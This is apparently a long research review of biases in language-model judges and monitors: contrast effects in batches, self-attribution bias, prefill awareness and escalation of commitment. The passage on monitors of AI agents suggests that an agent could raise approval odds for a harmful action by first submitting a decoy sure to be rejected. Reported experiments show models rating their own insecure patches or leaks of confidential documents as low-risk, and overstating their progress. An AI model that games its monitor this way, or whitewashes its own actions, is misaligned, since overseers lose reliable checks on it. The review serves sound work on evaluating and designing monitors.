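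The evidence for the plateau has limits. When Temkit repeated the first-word test on Llama 3.2 3B, the probabilities shifted again but did not level off cleanly at five turns. The main experiment also kept the mixture of answers fixed as the history grew. In a real task the mixture can change, and a judge's history might be evenly divided early on but contain mostly approvals by step 40. The judge's standard could then shift late in the task even if the length of the history has no effect.

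In a live conversation, a judge's own verdicts become part of its history, so a small pull toward approval could compound. A rough calculation suggests that the compounding would be limited. On Temkit's interpretation of the scores, raising the share of "yes" answers in the history from 10% to 90% makes a "yes" about 16 points more likely, or 0.2 points for each point of increase. If something else, such as a reworded instruction, makes the judge approve 5 points more often, the extra approvals in its history add another point, which then adds 0.2, and so on. If the pull is proportional, the total is 5 / (1 − 0.2), or 6.25 points. With the stronger pull that Yao and colleagues found in DeepSeek for near-identical cases, about 0.39 points for each point, the total is 8.2.

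A judge would slide toward approving everything only if each additional point of approvals in its history raised the chance of the next approval by at least one point. The largest effect Yao and colleagues measured was 0.71 points, with cases retrieved from a full database. By the definition of Temkit's bias score, the effect is slightly negative, so a judge's own approvals would counteract any drift toward leniency.

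## Reversal after an approval and position within a batch

A judge that has just approved one item may be less likely to approve the next. This is *contrast*, in which a verdict moves away from the ones before it. Since most verdicts follow an approval, contrast would usually make a judge stricter in the middle of a task than at the start.

People who decide one case after another also tend to reverse after an approval. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, examined 150,357 decisions by US asylum judges. The judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Among judges without extreme grant rates, the gap was 3.3 points for consecutive cases of the same legal type on the same day. In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed real loan files in random order. Officers whose pay did not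 depend on how the loans turned out were 8 points less likely to approve a file after approving the one before it. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the gap was 23 points, but it shrank to 5 when the experimenters paid for accuracy. Baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike straight after another strike, for pitches in the same location.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. Someone who thinks streaks are rare expects a weak case after a strong one, before looking at it. Alternatively, the next case may look weaker in comparison with a strong one. In the asylum and loan data, the quality of the previous case made no difference once the researchers accounted for the decision on it, which suggests that people were reacting to their own decisions. But the researchers measured quality imperfectly, so they could not rule out the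 second explanation. The same ambiguity affects experiments on language models.

### Thirty proposals in shuffled batches

Tianxi Li and Jie Ding, statisticians at the University of Minnesota, ran the main experiment on contrast in language model judges for *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in each of 200 batches, for a total of 6,000 verdicts per judge. The proposals were in a new random order in every batch, and all three judges received the same orders.

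Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that immediately followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that immediately followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Part of that gap could appear even if the judge ignored its earlier verdicts. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 proposals and always rejects the other 10. The next proposal's chance of being accepted is 19 in 29 (65.5%) after an accepted proposal and 20 in 29 (69.0%) after a rejected one. This difference of about 3.4 points arises only because no proposal appears twice in a batch. It is smaller if the judge's verdicts on a proposal vary from batch to batch. Gemini's gap is too large for this effect to explain all of it, though the lower end of its interval is only half a point above 3.4.

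There is also a distortion in the other direction. If a judge is generous in some batches and harsh in others, acceptances will cluster together in the generous ones, which looks like assimilation. A comparison of raw percentages mixes all these influences, so Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that has a separate term for each. In its longest form it is

log-odds of acceptance = q + b₁y₁ + b₂y₂ + b₃y₃ + f + s

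The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection, so zero means a 50% chance of acceptance. The terms are as follows.

- **q** is the quality of the proposal in the judge's eyes. Each of the 30 proposals has its own value, which removes the 1/29 problem.
- **y₁, y₂ and y₃** are the verdicts one, two and three places back, with 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. The *carryover* coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure their effects, and a negative value means contrast.
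- **f** applies only to the first proposal in a batch, which has no verdict before it.
- **s** is the judge's leniency in that particular batch, which varies around zero.

If only the previous verdict has an effect, a proposal with a quality of 0.8 in a batch of average strictness has log-odds of 0.8 after a rejection, which is a 69% chance of acceptance. If b₁ is −0.3, a value chosen for illustration, its log-odds after an acceptance are 0.5, or 62%. For an excellent proposal with a quality of 3, the same carryover lowers the chance only from 95% to 94%. Contrast in this model matters most for close calls, as earlier verdicts did in Temkit's and Yao's experiments.

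The estimate of b₁ was negative for all three judges. The judges differed in how far back the dependence reached and in how they treated the first proposal.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall acceptance rate | 68.6% | 67.5% | 56.7% |
| Earlier verdicts with a clear effect | The last one | The last and the third-last | Each of the last three |
| First-position effect | Not clear | Borderline | Clear, toward acceptance |
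| Standard deviation of s | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.65 |

Gemini's b₁ was −0.53, which would lower the chance of acceptance in the example from 69% to 57%. Claude's coefficients were −1.06, −0.38 and −0.31, so a proposal with a 69% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have a 28% chance after three acceptances.

Claude was also far more likely to accept the first proposal in a batch. In a simulation of six equally good proposals, using Claude's estimated coefficients for the first position and the previous verdict, the first proposal had a 91% chance of acceptance, the second 42%, and the remaining four 54%, 51%, 52% and 51%. The initial drop is the opposite of growing lenient, but the chances stay close to 50% after the second proposal. Gemini's simulated chances stayed between 66% and 70% throughout. Contrast alone therefore doesn't produce a steady trend in either direction, because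 each acceptance makes the next acceptance less likely and each rejection makes it more likely.

Acceptance rates varied widely between batches. A proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance from GPT-5.4-mini in an average batch would have about a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and about a 25% chance in one a standard deviation stricter. Someone comparing one lenient run with one strict run could easily attribute this variation to some other difference between them.

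Li and Ding checked the model on 100 new batches of the same proposals. With the estimated coefficients fixed, they simulated these batches 500 times to predict how often an acceptance or a rejection would follow each kind of verdict one, two or three places back. The 95% prediction intervals were narrow, between 1.3 and 5.5 percentage points wide, and contained the observed figure in 34 of 36 cases, about as many as expected. Both misses concerned GPT-5.4-mini, which accepted slightly more often two and three places after a rejection than the model predicted. The model therefore describes these judges well on these 30 proposals, but the check didn't test other material, and Li and Ding warn against assuming that other judges or tasks will show the same structure.

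The experiment also cannot separate a change in strictness from a change in the ability to tell good proposals from bad ones. The statistical model adds the same carryover to every proposal's log-odds, good or bad, so it can represent contrast only as a shift in the threshold. The analysis uses no correct answers for the proposals, so it cannot give a catch rate.

### Averages over shuffled batches

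Developers often shuffle the items, run many batches and average the verdicts on each item. Li and Ding prove that, with enough batches, this identifies the best item if the judge reacts only to its last verdict and the top two items differ enough in their chance of acceptance. Shuffling gives every item nearly the same mix of preceding verdicts, and a better item is more likely to be accepted whatever the preceding verdict was. The mixes differ slightly because an item never follows itself, so the proof requires a minimum gap. For 30 items, their formula gives a gap of about 2.3 points for a judge with Gemini's carryover and 6.4 points for one with Claude's b₁. The method may still work with a smaller gap, but the proof does not cover that case.

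Comparing two *groups* of items is riskier. Suppose group A contains two proposals with a quality of 0.8, and group B contains one at −1.2 and one at 2.8, so both groups average 0.8. The judge accepts each proposal in A 69% of the time, but accepts those in B 23% and 94% of the time, an average of 59%. Group A appears ten points better because acceptance rates flatten near 0% and 100%, so B's strong proposal raises the group's average acceptance rate less than its weak one lowers it.

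More data makes this error look more certain. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality, one group much more varied than the other. Simple averaging favoured the varied group in 83.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 98.1% with 150. The share that found a statistically significant difference, where none existed, rose from 18.1% to 54.9%. A significance test from the fitted model kept that share near the intended 5%.

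This counts as an error under Li and Ding's definition of a group's quality, which is the average of its items' log-odds. For someone who wants to know what share of each group a judge will accept, the acceptance rates are the right measure. But the problem does affect the search for growing leniency, because the early and late steps of a task are also two groups. If late steps vary more in quality, the approval rate can change over the task even when the average quality and the judge's standard stay the same.

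Li and Ding also tried both methods on real data, asking the judges whether pairs of statistical terms were meaningfully related. One technique had found 15 of the pairs and a rival technique had found another 15. Human raters in a published evaluation preferred the first technique. Simple averaging gave the same result for GPT-5.4-mini, was inconclusive for Claude, and significantly favoured the rival for Gemini. The fitted model matched the human evaluation for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude but was inconclusive for Gemini, which accepted 86% of the pairs, so its answers did little to separate the two techniques. The human evaluation is a weak standard, however, because it comes from the paper that introduced the preferred technique, and Li was that paper's first author.

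A *Williams square* can improve on random shuffling when the goal is to find the best item. It is a set of orders in which each item appears once in each position and directly follows every other item once. For four items, it looks like this.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Batch 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Batch 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Batch 4 | D | A | C | B |

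With random orders, one item may by chance come first more often than the others, which would be a large advantage with a judge like Claude. The square prevents this imbalance without any extra judging. In simulations with six items and Claude's coefficients, it raised the chance of picking the best item by 1.2 points with 6 batches, 2.0 with 12 and 3.1 with 18. With Gemini's coefficients, where the first position hardly mattered, it made no detectable difference. It doesn't help with comparisons between groups, because the error there comes from the averaging, not the order.

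### Lists of criteria

A judge that checks an answer against a list of criteria also works through a batch, but all its verdicts concern the same answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared judging the criteria together with judging them separately, at different points in the list. The small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was more lenient when it judged them together. It marked more criteria as true at every point, but the increase was much larger in the early and middle parts of the list than near the end. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

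In this experiment, the extra leniency appeared early in the list and faded as the list went on. If Qwen's earlier verdicts had caused it, the effect should have been weakest at the start, where there were few or none. The early increase suggests a cause present from the first criterion, such as the longer prompt or the need to produce many verdicts in one reply.

The fading is hard to interpret because the criteria stayed in their original order. Some criteria describe a fault, such as giving inaccurate information, so a "true" verdict on one of these counts against the answer. If such criteria tend to come late, a judge that became uniformly more generous would show a smaller increase in "true" verdicts near the end. Shuffling the criteria would show whether their order explains the fading.

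Batching also made it harder to tell some answers apart. The researchers trained other models on the judges' scores, comparing eight answers to each question. On science questions, for one of these models, Qwen gave all eight answers the same score in 2.6% of cases when it judged each criterion separately and 33.8% when it judged the criteria together. On medical questions, the share rose only from 8.4% to 10.4%.

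### Threshold priming

Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, had found contrast in batches before these studies. They use judges to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, and a 2013 study of human assessors showed that people grade passages more generously after seeing poor ones, an effect called *threshold priming*.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether the earlier passages in a batch affect how language models grade the later ones. They used four models and ten queries. Each batch ended with four or eight passages that human assessors had graded 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. The same final passages followed highly relevant passages (human grade 3) in one version and irrelevant passages (grade 0) in the other.

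GPT-4o gave the last four passages in a batch an average grade of 1.08 when the first four were relevant and 1.67 when they were irrelevant. With eight passages in each part, the averages were 1.29 and 2.06. For one query about the life cycle of a flea, the averages in the longer batches were 1.01 and 2.11. GPT-3.5 and the smaller of two Llama 2 models also gave lower grades after relevant passages, though the difference was smaller for the Llama model.

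The larger model, Llama 2 70B, showed contrast with four passages in each part but no significant difference with four followed by eight. With eight in each part, its average was slightly higher after relevant passages, at 1.75 against 1.70. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), so it is weak evidence of a reversal. The disappearance of contrast in longer batches is clearer.

In *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the effect by telling judges to adopt one of ten personalities, each tested in eight kinds of batch. A highly agreeable personality reduced the effect in all eight for two Llama 3 models and in none for GPT-3.5. No personality reduced it in all eight for all three models. The study counts how often the effect became smaller but does not measure whether the grades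 became more accurate, so a personality that made a judge give every passage the same grade would have scored perfectly.

### Why approvals can push in either direction

Recorded approvals raised some judges' approval rates in the previous section, but in Li and Ding's batches an acceptance made the next acceptance less likely. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

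The choice of judges is unlikely to fully explain the conflict, because Temkit's experiment, which reports assimilation, also used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The conflict may not be real, though. If Temkit's bias score matches its stated definition, "yes" was about 6 points more likely after a mostly-"no" history than after a mostly-"yes" one. That would be a contrast effect of about the size that Li and Ding observed.

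Another difference is that Temkit and Yao wrote the earlier verdicts into the prompt, while the judges in the batch experiments produced their own. A model might follow a record of past decisions as precedent but try to keep its own list balanced. The format could have a similar effect. A judge in a conversation with separate turns sees one item at a time, while a judge given a batch can compare the items and might decide in advance roughly how many to accept.

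A fixed quota of that kind does not fit Li and Ding's results well. Under a quota, an acceptance three places back would count as much as the most recent one, but Claude's most recent verdict had about three times the effect of the one three places back, and only the most recent had a clear effect on Gemini. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue used similar reasoning to argue against quotas as an explanation for asylum judges' decisions, because the judges reacted to a grant in the previous case but not to a grant two cases back when the case in between was denied.

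The most promising explanation is that past verdicts and past items have opposite effects on later decisions. In Yao's refund experiment, DeepSeek's decisions moved toward the recorded outcomes of past cases but away from the outcomes those cases deserved. When the recorded and deserved outcomes matched, the two effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a gap of only about eight points between approvals and denials. A judge that reacted a little less to the recorded outcomes, or a little more to the cases themselves, would have shown contrast.

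In shuffled batches, the proposals that a judge accepts are mostly the ones it considers good. The fitted model adjusts for the quality of the current proposal but not the previous one, so the carryover it estimates could come from either the previous proposal's acceptance or its quality. The threshold-priming experiments cannot separate the two either. Li and Ding's data could help, because each proposal directly follows each of the others about seven times in 200 batches. Comparing cases where the judge accepted a given preceding proposal with cases where it rejected that same proposal would show whether the verdict itself has an effect.

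Whether judges react mainly to the items or to their own verdicts matters for monitors of AI agents. If they react to the items, a long run of sound steps should make a doubtful step look worse, so the monitor would catch more harmful steps but also reject more acceptable ones. An agent could then make a harmful action look better by preceding it with something worse. If judges react to their own verdicts, the rejection itself helps the agent. By Claude's coefficients, the proposal that had a 28% chance after three acceptances would have a 53% chance of being accepted if the most recent of the three had been a rejection. So an agent could improve the odds for the action it wanted by first submitting one that was sure to be rejected. Resubmitting the *same* action may not help, since Kapetanovic found that judges marked a text down when they saw that it had failed before. No one appears to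 have tested such a decoy on a monitor, and the steps of a single task are much more closely connected than 30 unrelated proposals.

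## Leniency toward the judge's own earlier actions

An agent may review its own work, such as a patch (a set of changes to a program) it has just written or a message it is about to send. Asking for the review in the agent's existing conversation can be cheaper than starting a new one, because the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the text. But every earlier step appears in that conversation as the agent's own, which may make its reviews too generous.

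### Self-preference and self-attribution bias

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other models, perhaps because it favours text in its own style. Tests for self-preference compare different pieces of work, whereas tests for self-attribution bias use the same work and change whether the conversation presents it as the model's own.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas. They took the criteria that each output had failed and counted how often a judge wrongly marked them as met:

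self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference: the judge passes its own failures as often as those of unrelated models. On a test of following instructions, eleven of twelve judges had a ratio above 1, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. Even if GPT-5 passed all of its own failures, it passed at most about 5% of the unrelated models' failures. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 was good at catching failures in other models' code.

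A model that misunderstands a problem may write a wrong solution and then approve it because of the same misunderstanding, so a high ratio does not necessarily come from a preference for familiar text.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models choose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated all the sets from 1 to 7 without being told who had chosen them, and seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average rating. The difference shrank to 0.003 points once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges whose scores hardly varied. With those two included, it was 0.18 points. But self-preference did appear in a study of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*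 (2026), in which every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer.

### One action in three formats

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues published the main experiments on self-attribution bias in *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026). They report testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though they list eleven, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

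A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, or *turns*, which the software marks as coming from the user or the model. The experiments changed which turn an action appeared in. Suppose a model fixes a bug in a website's upload page with a patch that passes each uploaded file's name straight to the server's command line. An attacker could then choose a file name that makes the server run a harmful command. The same patch can reach the judge in three ways.

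| Format | What happens | Where the patch appears |
|---|---|---|
| New context | A user supplies the bug report and the patch and asks for a rating | In the user's message |
| Same turn | A user asks for a patch and a rating, and the model writes both in one reply | In the reply the model is still writing |
| Later turn | The model's reply contains the patch, and the user then asks for a rating of it | In the model's previous reply |

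If the model rates the patch's risk at 8 out of 10 in the new context and at 4 in the later turn, the 4-point difference is self-attribution bias.

Tests also differ in the source of the action. In an *on-policy* test, the model judges an action it generated. In an *off-policy* test, it judges a fixed action from elsewhere, which researchers can insert into the model's turn as if the model had produced it (*prefilling*).

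For the coding tests, Khullar and colleagues used real bug reports from open-source projects and kept those a weaker model had failed to resolve. In some of the projects, they planted instructions to write insecure code in comments made to look like a maintainer's notes. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. The computer-use tests included 200 fixed scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, and a simulation in which a model under threat of replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

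### Ratings, approvals and reversals

In the test of code correctness, GPT-5 rated its own patches, and the projects' official tests determined which ones worked. Khullar and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.99 when GPT-5 rated patches in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn, meaning the reply that contained the patch. GPT-5 therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a new context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn.

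The AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so its fall from 0.99 shows that GPT-5 became worse at telling working patches from faulty ones. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, which brought the two groups closer together. Adding a point to every rating would have left the AUROC unchanged. Part of the narrowing may be a ceiling effect, because a working patch already rated 9 can gain at most one point on a scale that ends at 10.

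The 0.99 figure is surprisingly high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had separate agents review finished patches from the same underlying model on 100 difficult programming tasks. The AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. The faulty patches in Khullar's test were evidently much easier to recognise. On harder tasks, a reviewer may already be so poor at telling good patches from faulty ones that leniency toward its own work would barely lower its AUROC.

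Khullar and colleagues also asked models whether to approve the insecure patches. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when it was presented as the model's own. Because every patch in this test was insecure, the result shows that the model caught fewer insecure patches, but not whether it became more lenient or worse at telling insecure patches from secure ones.

The largest rating changes occurred in the computer-use tests. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

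Some features of these computer-use tests may exaggerate the effect. In the new context the action was hypothetical, but in the other formats the model had apparently already taken it, so authorship was not the only difference. The analysis also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer one. A model that denied taking an action might well have rated it harshly.

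When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the harmfulness of code with different reasoning budgets, the bias did not shrink consistently as the budget grew, so too little reasoning is an unlikely cause. The reasoning starts from the same conversation as the rating, so a model inclined to defend its action may just produce a longer defence. In some cases the bias did weaken with more reasoning, and Khullar and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning made the exchange less like the one in which the model had acted. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on their instruction-following test.

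### Stated authorship and the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new context, with statements attributing them to the judge, to another model or to nobody. A given model's average risk ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whichever attribution it saw. The same model rated the risk much lower when the patch was placed in its own turn.

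A model can ignore a user's claim about who wrote a patch, but a patch in the model's own turn is part of the exchange it is continuing. Khullar and colleagues suggest that this leniency may come from training, because developers train models to behave as coherent agents, and an agent that keeps to its earlier course may also defend it.

An experiment on self-correction shows how much the turn alone can matter. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. Tsui measured the difference as a "blind spot":

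blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model succeeds if it reaches the right answer despite the error. A model that succeeds 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its success rate. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

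Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models could often recognise the errors. Tsui compared the internal activity of two small models in the two situations. Subtracting the average difference from a model's activity while it processed an error in its own reply made it correct more errors, whereas a random change of the same size generally did not. This is evidence that the models' internal representation of whose turn it is affects whether they correct a mistake.

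Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data with few examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models had little or none. Khullar found that reasoning did not reliably help, but on a different task. Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves without being asked to check their replies, whereas Khullar's were always asked for a rating. A model that learns to interrupt itself may not become stricter when it rates a finished action.

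The effect was harder to measure on errors that the models had made themselves. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had left uncorrected in their own replies when the same mistakes appeared in a user's message. Tsui treats this as a lower bound, since a model that misses an error in both places may lack the knowledge to spot it.

Other studies have found that stated authorship affects ratings. After the blind ratings, Chae and colleagues labelled sets of story elements as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Sets labelled as the model's own scored an average of 0.43 points higher, about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, regardless of who had actually chosen them. The half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues describe is about 5% of their range, so the results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A label may have a small effect, while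 placing the work in the model's own turn may have a larger one.

Authorship labels do not always make a judge more generous. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores. In the medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, telling judges which model had written each answer reduced their self-preference by about 8%.

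Labeling an earlier answer as another model's may also make a model less likely to keep it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a model was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see that answer. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model. The tested model then changed its answer 33.2% of the time with the first answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. Khullar and colleagues tested their labels only in new contexts, so a label might still reduce leniency toward an action in the judge's own turn.

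The role that instructions assign to a model can affect how it assigns blame when the evidence is unclear. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 records of failures that could plausibly be the agent's fault or the result of outside circumstances. Six models each assigned blame twice, once in the role of the agent and once as an outside auditor. For failures between two agents, the models excused the agent in the first role and blamed it in the second in 23% to 31% of cases, and did the reverse in 3% to 10%. These records had no correct answer, so the experiment does not show which role gives better judgments, but a change of role could change a monitor's verdict on borderline steps.

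### Fixed examples and prefilled turns

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, which can hide self-attribution bias. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and later-turn formats, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when GPT-5 rated its own. The judge differed as well as the authorship, so Claude might simply have been less susceptible to the bias. But Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches in many combinations, and ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own. A developer who tested only on fixed examples might therefore expect an AUROC of 0.99 from a monitor that achieves 0.89 once deployed.

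Some models still underestimated risk in the off-policy test with fixed computer-use scenarios, even though they had not produced the actions. In another off-policy test, on essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of ten models became harsher, giving higher average harmfulness ratings when the conversation presented the essay as their own. The shifts ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

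A model may react differently to a prefilled action because it can tell that the text is not its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect inserted text, using everyday preferences such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They established which option a model consistently chose, then inserted text into its turn that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written.

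Models also returned to their usual preference without identifying the inserted text. Wang and colleagues call this *resistance* and measure it separately from *detection*. Claude Opus 4.5 showed one without the other in 32% to 40% of trials. An unfamiliar style mainly affected detection, while a conflict with the model's preferences mainly affected resistance. A test that uses inserted text could therefore give a wrong result even if the model, when asked, accepts the text as its own.

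In transcripts of seriously misaligned actions, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the prefilled turns. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of the model's own misconduct, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown actions it had taken. Models also relied on superficial clues. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that a testing tool had left in another model's messages. Some models, notably Gemini models and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim programming runs as their own when the runs had succeeded. In the same test, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful runs.

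These findings suggest that prefilled tests may underestimate leniency toward a model's own actions, because the model may treat the inserted action as someone else's. This is less of a problem if awareness of the insertion affects a model only when someone asks about it. In ordinary conversations with a replaced turn, models told only to continue almost never mentioned the replacement. The same uncertainty applies to experiments, such as Temkit's, that write earlier verdicts into a judge's history.

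The tendency to disown failures is hard to reconcile with the coding results. If models treated faulty patches as someone else's work, their ratings should have risen mainly for working patches, but Khullar and colleagues found that they rose mainly for faulty ones. The discrepancy may come from the models they tested, or a model's answer to "did you write this?" may have little to do with how it rates the work.

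### Own actions in a long run

Self-attribution bias would produce a position effect only if it grew during the task, since a constant bias would make an agent equally generous about steps 3 and 40. The bias could grow if the agent's accumulating output strengthened the impression that it was judging itself, or if the agent became more committed to its plan. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) calls an agent's attachment to its own earlier queries and plans "inertia bias."

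Khullar's experiments give little indication of how the bias changes with distance. GPT-5's discrimination was slightly worse in the same turn than in a later one, but approvals of insecure patches rose most in a later turn. The later turn also came immediately after the action, so the experiments cannot show what happens after dozens of further steps. To find out, an experimenter could place the same faulty action early and late in a run and have the agent rate it both in its own conversation and in a new context:

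growth in bias = (own rating − new-context rating, late) − (own rating − new-context rating, early)

If the new-context judge receives the same record at each point, subtracting its rating from the original judge's removes much of the effect of changing evidence and transcript length. If the difference between the two ratings is 2 points early in the task and 3 points late in the task, the bias has grown by 1 point.

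As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of this kind in long agent runs. Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were simple and that they did not study realistic tasks with many turns. They also did not test *compaction*, in which software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. If the software puts the summary in a user's message, the agent's earlier actions no longer appear in its own turns, and it might suddenly become less lenient toward them.

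The closest recent evidence comes from *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, carried out household tasks in a simulator and reported before each action which requirements they had met. All eight overestimated their progress more in the later stages, when their estimates exceeded their actual progress by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. In one run, a model dropped a piece of bread, saw its empty hand and reported that it had finished eating, although the bread was still visible on the floor.

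Yang and colleagues suggest that what looks like growing leniency may result from the task getting harder during a run. Early on, a model that reports no completed requirements is usually right. Later it has to check which actions worked and whether earlier achievements still hold. Yang and colleagues did not ask the models to assess another agent's run, so the experiment cannot show whether the models were generous to themselves or would have made the same mistakes when judging another agent.

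Mistaken self-assessments can lead to further mistakes because each report becomes part of the record that the model reads in the next round. When a model wrongly reported progress and also revised its forecast of the final result, the forecast rose by an average of 30.6 points and its accuracy fell by 27.3 points. This feedback could make the model increasingly overconfident even if its initial bias toward its own actions stayed constant.

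In the coding study, separate reviewers showed the opposite trend, becoming more pessimistic as a run progressed. Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers built on the same model as the agent to estimate the chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of a run's steps. GPT-5.2 Codex's average estimate fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 87% to 67%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 58% to 17%. The estimates fell by similar amounts whether the run later succeeded or failed, so the reviewers did not clearly get better at recognising failures. Self-attribution was less likely to affect them because they were reviewing another agent's run. But the household and coding tasks are too different to conclude that self-attribution caused the opposite trends.

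An agent can also overrate its work because it lacks the evidence to judge it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a small pilot in which an agent repeatedly edited a website to increase simulated sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups failed to rise in 56% of them. A separate, stronger model that could read the website's files but not the sign-up figures also judged badly. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. When the files showed whether a task had succeeded, this separate judge stopped accepting false progress. Without the separate judge, it would have been easy to attribute all of the agent's errors to self-attribution bias.

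Khullar and colleagues say developers can largely avoid self-attribution bias by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. A monitor that already receives each action in a separate call should therefore be much less exposed to this bias than an agent that reviews itself in the same conversation. But if the monitor and the agent are the same model, self-preference can remain, and the monitor may still miss an error for the same reason the agent made it.

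## Commitment, pressure to finish, and claims that arrive late

A judge could approve a bad step late in a task because it has already approved the plan behind that step. Psychologists call the human version of this *escalation of commitment*, in which people keep putting money or effort into a failing course of action because they have already invested in it. A judge could do this without self-attribution bias, since it can be committed to a plan that it knows another agent wrote.

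Carrying on can be the right decision. If a project has used up $9 million and needs another $1 million, the $9 million is gone either way, and finishing makes sense if the finished project is worth more than $1 million. Continuing is escalation only if the money already spent changes the decision. A monitor can reasonably treat its earlier approvals as evidence that a plan is sound, but that evidence loses its value once the plan starts to fail.

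### Investment in a failing division

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic experiment on people to look for escalation in o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model played an executive who gave $10 million of research funding to one of a company's two divisions. It then saw five years of results and split another $20 million between the divisions. In half of the trials, a predecessor had made the first choice instead. In the original experiment, people were most likely to keep funding a division when it had failed and they had chosen it themselves.

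| Who chose the division | Second investment if it had done well | Second investment if it had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

o4-mini showed no escalation. It gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money, and slightly less if it had chosen that division itself. In those trials the prompt also warned the model that its job depended on sound judgment, which may explain the small difference.

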